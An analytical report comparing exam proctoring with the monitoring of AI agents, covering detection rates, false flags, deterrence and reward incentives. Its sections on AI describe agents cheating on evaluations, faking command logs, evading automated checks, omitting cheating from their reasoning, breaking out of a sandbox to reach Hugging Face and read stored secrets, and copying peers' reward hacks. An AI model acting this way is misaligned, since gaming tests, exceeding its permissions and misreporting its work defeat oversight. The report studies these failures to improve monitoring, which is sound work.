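When Motherboard, a technology news site, asked Proctorio about the trial, company spokesperson David Lux pointed to three other studies that were "multi-disciplinary and with a more robust sample size". The Twente trial did have a small sample from a single discipline, as its researchers had acknowledged. But the three studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate how much students cheat and what they think of proctoring. None of them was a controlled experiment, so they don't show what share of cheats the software catches.

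In *Setting the Record Straight*, a more general defence of its product, Proctorio explains that the software only flags behaviour for an exam administrator, who makes the final decision, and accepts that online proctoring is not "cheat-proof". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the software decides by itself who cheated. But the administrator's review doesn't help catch cheats the software misses, because an administrator has little reason to study an unflagged recording.

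The company also cites research by Jenelle Conaway, an accounting professor at George Mason University, who found that students stopped looking up answers on the homework site Chegg once their exams were proctored. The Twente researchers agree that proctoring prevents some easy cheating. None of the six cheaters in their study tried anything as obvious as sitting next to a friend.

Six is a small number, and it is possible to work out how much it can show. If the software catches each cheat with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, it misses all six with probability (1 − *p*)^6. That probability falls to 5% when:

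*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

The trial is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 39% (one-sided 95% bound). At any higher rate, a result of zero out of six would occur less than one time in twenty. The same calculation for the human reviewers, who caught one of six, gives an upper bound of about 58%.

Six cases are too few to support Bergmans and colleagues' conclusion that Proctorio's sensitivity, the share of cheaters it detects, is very close to zero. The cases were also not fully independent, since the cheaters knew one another and compared ideas, and several chose similar methods. If they amounted to only three separate attempts, the upper bound on Proctorio's sensitivity would rise to 63%.

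Even a 39% detection rate would mean that the software missed about three in five cheats. These were computer science students using technical methods, so they were probably much better at cheating than most. That makes them a sensible group to test for a licensing exam, where a candidate can buy skilled help, but not for a weekly quiz. The software may do better against less prepared students, though an earlier, informal test at Twente gives some reason to doubt this, because ordinary cheat sheets were almost undetectable too.

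### Errors in recognising faces

A monitor can also fail at the simpler task of checking who is sitting the exam. Burgess and colleagues tested the face recognition model in Examplify on four large collections of photographs. They measured how often it failed to recognise the right person (a false non-match) and how often it accepted the wrong one (a false match).

The model's false non-match rate, which is how often it rejected the right person, averaged 11.47%, or about one comparison in nine. It varied from 0.66% to 22% between collections. The false match rate, which is how often the model accepted the wrong person, varied from 0.42% to 21%, and was highest for the collection in which the model hardly ever rejected the right person. Other models had the same trade-off. VGG-Face rejected the right person in only 1.9% to 4.1% of comparisons, but accepted the wrong person in 42% to 83%.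 Burgess and colleagues describe such models as little more than "security theatre".

Changes in lighting made the errors much worse, which matters for an exam that begins in daylight and ends after dark. A more recent reference photo made little difference. The errors also varied by race, but which group had more of them depended on the photos, so a vendor can't easily correct the bias. In one collection of photos, Examplify's model failed to match 20% of images of Black people and 13% of images of White people. In another, both rates were about 1% or lower, and the rate for White people was slightly higher.

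A false non-match at the start can stop an honest student from beginning the exam. A later one sends the student's recording to a human reviewer, who may already suspect the student because of the flag. Repeated checks add to the risk. If each check wrongly failed 11.47% of honest students and the errors were independent, about 46% would fail at least one of five checks. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so a student in a badly lit room fails repeatedly while most others pass every time. Burgess and colleagues recommend that people check identity instead.

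### When most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor can flag more honest people than cheats if cheating is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 candidates sit an exam and 200 cheat. The monitor catches 90% of the cheats, which is far better than any result in the Twente trial, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest candidates. It then flags 180 cheats and 490 honest candidates.

| Invented example | Candidates | Flagged |
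|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 200 | 180 |
| Honest candidates | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are of candidates who cheated. The monitor wrongly flags a small share of honest candidates, but there are so many honest candidates that the false flags outnumber the true ones. If 2,000 candidates cheated instead of 200, the same monitor would produce 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, and 82% of its flags would be right. How likely a flag is to be right therefore depends on how common cheating is, which an exam body usually doesn't know.

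California held its bar exam online in October 2020 with ExamSoft's software. The ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reported that 8,920 people took the exam online and 3,190 of them, nearly 36%, had their videos flagged. Applicants said that the problems were largely technical, and many learned of them only when they received a violation notice. Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* (2020) reported that the State Bar had cleared about 86% of those flagged by the end of December, leaving 432. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* reported that the bar had affirmed 47 violations.

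That is about one affirmed violation for every 68 people flagged. Some of the others may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and nobody knows how many of the 5,730 people the software did not flag cheated. But if only those 47 people cheated, the software flagged about 35% of honest candidates, seven times the rate in the invented example. Human review protected most of these candidates from a penalty, but it took weeks, during which they might have feared for their careers.

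### Cheating in AISI's tests

AISI's July 2026 study examined cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its cybersecurity tests. AISI did not prompt them to cheat. As in the exams, it did not know in advance which runs involved cheating, so it relied on its language-model monitor to find them. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

AISI presented the rates in charts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the same percentages and a count for GPT-5.4 of 67 runs out of 475. The last column below is a rough 95% range, calculated here from the number of runs.

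| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5% to 10% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The ranges may also be too narrow, because runs of the same task are not fully independent. The monitor may have missed more cheating by some models than by others, for example because AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

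More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, along with the model's ability. The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

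AISI also reviews runs by hand before publishing any capability result. To its knowledge, it has never published a result that a model got by cheating, but it wouldn't know about a cheat that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

### Asking the model

Asking the agent whether it had cheated would take much less work. When AISI tried this, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks the models may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases. A student who believed notes were permitted would give the same kind of answer, and an exam body would still have to void the score.

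The chain of thought was also an unreliable way to detect cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases, because it controls how much it writes before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

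The chain of thought is still useful if GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning shows some sign of the action in the other 60% of cases, because it gives a monitor evidence that no proctor has. But a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss a large share of the cheating, so it has to check the actions as well.

*Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents published in November, had a more encouraging result. The researchers gave Anthropic's models programming tasks, many in versions that were impossible to complete honestly. A language model acting as a judge caught all 55 cases of cheating and raised false alarms on 5 of 202 other runs. It did equally well when it read only the agent's final report, which suggests these agents were fairly open about what they had done.

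The two findings may not conflict, because AISI asked about rule-breaking in hacking tasks, where the line between permitted and forbidden attacks is harder to draw. Cheating is also easier to recognise when the task is impossible, since a claim of success is a strong clue. And a judge that relies on agents' reports will do worse when those reports are less frank.

### When models make good monitors

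Other studies found that language models can be poor judges of agents. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which also used a language model to find cheating in hacking tasks, mentions an earlier benchmark on which the best model judged the safety of agents' records correctly only 74.42% of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied a different problem, agents that say they have finished a task when they have not, using more than 11,000 records from two sets of tests. In one group of coding agents that explicitly reported on their own work, 75.8% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. Language models were poor at spotting these claims. For the same amount of human review, simple programs that check which words appear in a record found four to eight times as many as the best language model.

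The difference probably comes from where the evidence is. If an agent opens a file it was told not to open, the command is in the record and a careful reader can find it. If it says it booked a flight but the booking failed, the record may look normal, and only the booking system shows the failure. The researchers therefore recommend checking the agent's claims directly against its environment when the stakes are high, with the simple programs as a first filter.

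When agents rarely misbehave, a monitor's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags. At the rates AISI found, cheating is common enough for flags to be useful. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 runs involve cheating and a monitor is as accurate as the judge in *Truthgate*. It would catch all 1,000 and raise about 220 false alarms, so more than four in five flags would be right. But the serious incidents Anthropic found in July 2026 involved only six of 141,006 runs. A monitor with the same false alarm rate would raise about 3,500 false alarms while finding those six. An operator looking for such rare incidents therefore needs a monitor with a much lower false alarm rate, or several checks in a row.

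A false alarm about an agent does less harm than one about a student. It usually takes some staff time and perhaps delays a test, but it doesn't put anybody's career at risk, so an operator can reasonably accept many more false alarms than a bar association can.

### One model, three scores

Cheating can also make a test result almost meaningless, even when the tester detects it. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using its time horizon measure, which estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it detected cheating.

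| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This seems fair for an exam, where a student who cheats forfeits the mark, but it may underestimate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the range is so wide. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

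METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A school can ask a student to sit another exam under closer supervision. METR could also run its tasks again, but the same model would probably cheat again on the same tasks. METR needs tasks where the shortcuts no longer work, or instructions that make the model less likely to take them. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

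### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before and after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the alarms did not always lead to effective action. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board about a month earlier, and had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

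The next alert came on 5 July, after the store had crashed. This time staff acted, but they treated the problem as a flaw in one service and soon let testing resume.

On 19 July, an alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual activity involving the store's accounts. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. Responding within an afternoon might be quick enough against a human intruder, but these agents did a lot of damage before OpenAI began stopping them.

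Many warnings of possible cheating also go unreviewed. ProctorU, a proctoring company, found that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that AI tools had flagged as suspicious. The company had a reason to publicise the problem, because it sells human proctoring and released the figure when it announced that it would stop selling proctoring by AI alone. However, a University of Iowa audit, which did not come from ProctorU, found that faculty reviewed only 14% of flagged sessions. If most flags are false, busy teachers may learn to ignore them all, including the correct ones.

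### What OpenAI's new monitoring would have done

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it did not run them on the tests involved in the incident. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, traps that an agent should have no reason to touch, and automatic probes that check whether its controls still work.

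The rules for responding have also changed. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now, when a monitor pages staff about one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied and used to make them better at finding this kind of behaviour, and monitors usually do well on cases their designers had in mind. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised in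 the thousands of runs where nothing serious happened.

More than a day of warning is also much less than staff had from the alert of 27 June, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring. If OpenAI had notified staff within 30 minutes of the alert on 19 July, and staff had paused the tests within another 30 minutes, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

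### What a proctor and an agent monitor can see

A tester can know far more about an agent's test than a proctor can know about a student's exam, although each has blind spots.

| | Proctor of a home exam | Monitor of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Sees the face, part of the room and usually the screen | Can read every logged command and its result |
| Reasoning | Has no access to it | Can often read a chain of thought, which may leave out the cheating |
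| Attention | Gets bored and skips to the highlights | Can read every record, but may misjudge it |
| Outside help | Misses what happens off camera | May miss messages between runs if it checks each run alone |
| Second attempt | Cannot replay the student's decision | Can restart the agent from an earlier point and change the conditions |

Testers could use the advantage in the last row more often. Anthropic used it with Mythos 5 after its own incidents. By contrast, a proctor who sees a student glance down can only guess what the student was looking at.

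Even when a record is complete, someone or something has to read it, and the records of OpenAI's agents were too long for Wijk and colleagues to read in full themselves. The Twente reviewers had recordings short enough to watch, but the cameras had not captured the cheating.

### Test takers who adapt to the monitor

The Twente cheats knew that Proctorio looks for unusual behaviour, and some took care to behave normally. Agents can adapt to their monitors too. OpenAI found that some of its models tried to mislead the automated graders, although none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents putting more effort into evading automated checks than into avoiding detection by people. This may only show that the agents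 expected a program to mark their work, and they might be less open if they expected a person to read it.

A fall in detected cheating can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because a developer that notices ordinary cheating would probably also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR already had some grounds for concern, because the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

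Training can make cheating harder to catch. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but learn not to mention it. OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought for this reason, and METR credits OpenAI for that. OpenAI's new training does reward models for how they complete a task as well as whether they complete it. Whether this produces honest agents or agents that cheat more carefully will depend partly on how well the graders can tell them apart.

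In *Truthgate*, one model, Sonnet, was found cheating on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 8 when the researchers told it that an AI reviewer would read its whole session. Sonnet could have cheated less or hidden its cheating better. The researchers also tested the judge that detected the cheating on 140 cheats they had written themselves, some of them disguised. It caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 20 innocent decoys. This makes it more likely that Sonnet cheated less, although an agent might still find a disguise that the researchers hadn't thought of.

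Exam bodies could do the same by paying people to cheat in live exams without telling the proctors, then publishing the share the proctors catch. People who test agents can plant known examples of cheating much more cheaply. They should repeat the test for each new model, disguising the cheating in new ways, because a monitor that caught earlier methods may miss new ones.

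## Why test takers cheat and what restrains them

A monitor that misses most cheating can still prevent some of it if test takers believe it might catch them. The Twente trial couldn't measure this effect, because the researchers had asked six students to cheat in a mock exam with nothing at stake. Studies that compare scores in real courses with and without proctoring come closer to measuring it.

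### Scores with and without a camera

*Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) studied two online courses that introduced webcam recording for their high-stakes exams. Average scores fell in both courses, although their structure, content and assessments stayed the same.

This design is a quasi-experiment because nobody randomly assigned students to take the exam with or without a camera. Dendir and Maxwell can rule out a change in the assessments as the cause of the lower average, but a weaker class could also have lowered it. It is less likely that both courses got a weaker class just when the cameras were introduced.

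Most of the other studies also found lower scores under proctoring. Woldeab and Brothen (2024), in *Exploring the Impact*, describe a 2017 study by Alessio and colleagues of 147 online students. Almost half took a test under remote proctoring, and the rest had only a lockdown browser. The proctored students scored significantly lower and finished in half the time. Alessio and Maurer later found that average grades across 29 classes dropped sharply after video proctoring began. Gibson and Kuhn (2024), in *E-Proctoring Tools*, compared two groups, 57 students in all, who took identical accounting tests. The group with a camera and a locked browser scored lower and finished faster.

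Hylton, Levy and Dringus (2016), in *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, got a weaker result. Two groups took the same exams in the same course with the same instructor, but a proctor watched only one group by webcam. The unproctored group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The proctored group again finished sooner. Fendler, Beard and Godbey write that most of the studies they discuss, which include Dendir and Maxwell's, have small samples or a poor "after-the-fact" design.

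### Why scores might fall

The obvious explanation is that students cheat less when they think someone is watching. Gibson and Kuhn interpret their results this way, and the proctored students' shorter times are consistent with it, since looking up answers takes time. In a survey by Hylton and colleagues after the exams, unproctored students also saw more opportunity to cheat.

But a camera could lower an honest student's score too. Woldeab and Brothen surveyed students on a course that used Proctorio, and the students leaned towards agreeing that it made them anxious, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Gibson and Kuhn cite a study that found 14.1% underperformance in online exams, which they link to anxiety about the new format and the proctoring. But Woldeab and Brothen's earlier research suggests that proctoring can make students more anxious without lowering their scores much.

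The shorter times are also ambiguous, because a student who dislikes the camera may hurry to finish and lose marks by spending less time thinking.

A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing scores on questions whose answers are easy to find online with scores on questions whose answers aren't. If the camera mainly prevents cheating, scores should fall mostly on the easily searched questions. Stress and haste should lower scores on both kinds. Without such a comparison, the fall in scores doesn't measure how much cheating the camera prevented, though it probably prevented some.

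### How weak detection can deter

Suppose that a student would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if caught, and believes that the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating is worthwhile, on this simple calculation, only if:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

The two sides are equal when *p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the student thinks expulsion would be fifty times as bad as a better grade would be good, *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. A monitor that caught only one cheat in 50 would then be just enough to deter this student.

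In the formula, *p* is the detection rate the student expects, which may differ from the true rate. The Twente trial was compatible with any true rate up to about 39%, but a student who has never heard of the trial may assume that the software detects all cheating. A student who buys help from someone who has beaten the software many times will put *p* close to zero. The threat of detection therefore deters casual cheats more than well-prepared ones, whom a licensing board has most reason to fear.

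Deciding whether to cheat involves more than weighing gains and losses. Gibson and Kuhn use the fraud triangle, a model from fraud investigation that attributes cheating to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation (finding a reason to treat it as acceptable). They cite a survey of 476 business students in which all three were significant determinants of cheating. Of these three factors, proctoring mainly reduces opportunity.

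All three appear in the reasoning of one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR, the agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task resembles pressure, the other agents' conduct resembles an excuse, and the gap in OpenAI's sandbox was the opportunity. The resemblance suggests considering the same three factors when looking for ways to restrain an agent, though it doesn't show that the agent felt anything like a student's pressure.

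### Shortcuts that earn rewards

Unlike a student, an AI agent has no degree to lose, and the closest thing to a penalty is a low reward in training. But training also strengthens any shortcut that the grader rewards, even if the model rarely tries shortcuts at first.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a very hard training task. It works honestly in 990 of them and succeeds twice. In the other ten it tries a shortcut, which fools the grader eight times. Eight of the ten rewarded attempts are cheats, so training mostly strengthens the cheating. If half of the honest attempts had succeeded, the same eight cheats would have been under 2% of the rewarded attempts. If the task had been impossible, every rewarded attempt would have been a cheat.

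OpenAI found real cases of cheating when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July incident. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test set-up that let it see the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator control of its environment, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI accepts that finding hidden shortcuts is sometimes the desired behaviour, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts during training.

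During one of the internal research model's training runs, agents probed their environment for weaknesses more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common. OpenAI thinks this began when agents carried over habits from training in which it had allowed them to cooperate.

OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July, which seems about right. The rise in probing during training and the later break-in are consistent with that, but OpenAI would need to train a similar model without rewarding the shortcuts to show how much the rewards mattered. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's own review, since the outside investigation did not cover it.

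### Tasks that no model had solved

The hacking test put agents in a similar position. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

A stronger model might solve some of the unsolved tasks, but the test's creators had warned that a fraction might be impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main board could not complete its task in the intended way, because the software flaw it was supposed to exploit could never have revealed the answer.

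An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, which explains part of the 93%. An agent that can't solve its task keeps running, with more time to find the board and more reason to ask for help. This still suggests that unsolved tasks are a cause, but the figure doesn't show that agents on solvable tasks would have behaved better if they had run as long.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning agents were allowed, which for some was far more than its products allow. Longer reasoning could have this effect by giving an agent more time to find and join the board, without making it less scrupulous. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of doing so in each hour, its chance would be about 10% over 10 hours and about 63% over 100 hours.

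A tester who sets an impossible task and leaves thousands of persistent agents working on it should expect some to look for another way to pass. An exam ends at a fixed time, and a student who can't answer a question can usually leave it blank and earn marks on others. Each ExploitGym agent had only one task, and agents rarely gave up.

### Rules in the prompt

Clear instructions seem to make a large difference. In its products, OpenAI gives models a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, that encourages them to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The models in the July tests did not have it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It used the test to compare the production prompt and software with the simpler prompts it uses for research models.

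In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the production set-up could cut the rate of such attacks to under 1% of the baseline. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate, and it changed the prompt and the software together, so we can't tell which did more. Its report calls the software Codex, its coding product, in one passage and ChatGPT in another. OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" this far, so it's unclear how typical the result was. The company was testing its own products, but the reduction is so large that it would still matter even if the estimate were well off.

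Some of the misbehaviour may have been easy to prevent. Telling students that notes are forbidden stops those who weren't sure, though not those determined to cheat. But many of the July agents knew they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, and that ethical doubts rarely limited their actions. None of them alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

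A hundredth of the baseline may also be too many when agents can communicate, because even one agent can be too many. The same reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

### What the agent expects the grader to reward

Students cheat less if they expect someone to check, and some agents do too. In *Truthgate*, Sonnet was found cheating on fewer tasks when the researchers told it that an AI reviewer would read its session. The ExploitGym agents also expected a check but responded by trying to fake the record of their actions.

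Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% faked the recorded result of at least one command, although the cases they found were small trials. These faked results were in records that OpenAI provided, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it saw had affected its logs. One of the two accounts may need correcting, or they may refer to different logs.

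OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examined how much a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its grader wants (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

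The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They described the grader's preferences in documents rather than in the prompt, because a model that reads about such preferences in its prompt may suspect a test and change its behavior.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
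|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed otherwise. A tester whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen only the increase in honesty and might have thought training had improved the model's character. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on some other tasks, though its strength varied. These versions of o3 were research models without the safety training OpenAI gives its products, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to released models.

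The result is partly encouraging because it suggests that a good grader can restrain even a model that acts mostly to raise its score. The restraint might disappear wherever the model infers that no grader is present or that it can fool the grader. Researchers can look for this with a honeypot, which is a staged opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic published a study of models' behaviour in honeypots in November 2026.

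### Cheating by example

The July agents could also see one another's work, which may have mattered as much as the tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, tested the effect of other agents in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave them programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified, so they had an honest way out that the ExploitGym agents lacked.

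Working alone, agents mostly behaved well. When they could open a shared file of their teammates' work, their behaviour depended on what was in it. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
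| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed it and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The fourth row comes closest to testing deterrence. Agents read a note saying that a teammate had been caught and punished, and more than two thirds copied the cheat anyway. The note didn't say what the penalty was, or that they would be punished too. Still, a student who saw a classmate expelled for a trick would probably be more hesitant to try it the next day.

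Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents working alone that had seen no cheat, only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. But the teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass, which would explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. An operator who leaves a rejected cheat in a shared file therefore shows agents how to cheat, even while warning them against it.

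Replacing an agent may remove much of the influence of its earlier teammates, as long as the shared file is clean. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI found that OpenAI's models cheated somewhat more often than Anthropic's, which is another reason not to rank developers on one kind of task.

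Vaid compares the agents with people, who break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. The research on people includes work on littering in public places, so it supports a general tendency but doesn't show how often students copy each other's cheating in exams. Students have less chance than the agents to copy successful cheats, because an exam hall has no shared file showing which ones the examiner accepted, though they do hear rumours about which ones worked.

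In ordinary software work, agents need to read one another's code, so an operator can't simply separate them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure an honest agent's warning arrives before that. Separation is easier and better in an exam, where nobody needs to see anyone else's answers.

### No career to lose

Students and AI agents differ most clearly in how punishment affects them. A law student caught cheating may lose the chance to practice law, and fear of that can deter students from cheating in the first place. A developer can stop an agent or give it a score of zero, but this does little to deter an agent that already expects to fail.

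Wijk and colleagues describe some July agents that went further and volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the rest of the group fool the scorer. Several had already seen the answer illegitimately and believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. A student might share notes with a friend, but few would deliberately fail a final exam so that strangers could learn how the marking works.

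Unlike a university, an AI developer can retrain the test taker. OpenAI is adding rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stay within their original permissions even when they encounter exposed passwords or persuasive agents. It will set thresholds at which signs of misbehaviour during training lead to containment or correction. OpenAI says it is already building many of these changes into its next models.

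Rewarding an agent for stopping instead of cheating can also teach it to give up on tasks it could have solved honestly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the grader misses 40% of cheats. A cheat then earns 0.4 on average, so stopping has to earn more than 0.4 to be the better choice. But if stopping earns 0.5, the model will also learn to give up on a difficult task that it could solve honestly three times in ten, because an honest attempt earns only 0.3 on average.

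The developer can avoid this by rewarding a stop only when the task really is broken, which requires knowing which tasks are broken. Alternatively, it can penalize detected cheating. If the grader catches 60% of cheats and the penalty is one point, the same as the reward for an undetected cheat, then cheating earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, which is worse than stopping for no reward. This is the same calculation the student makes, and it has the same weakness, because a model that learns to hide its cheating is less likely to be caught.
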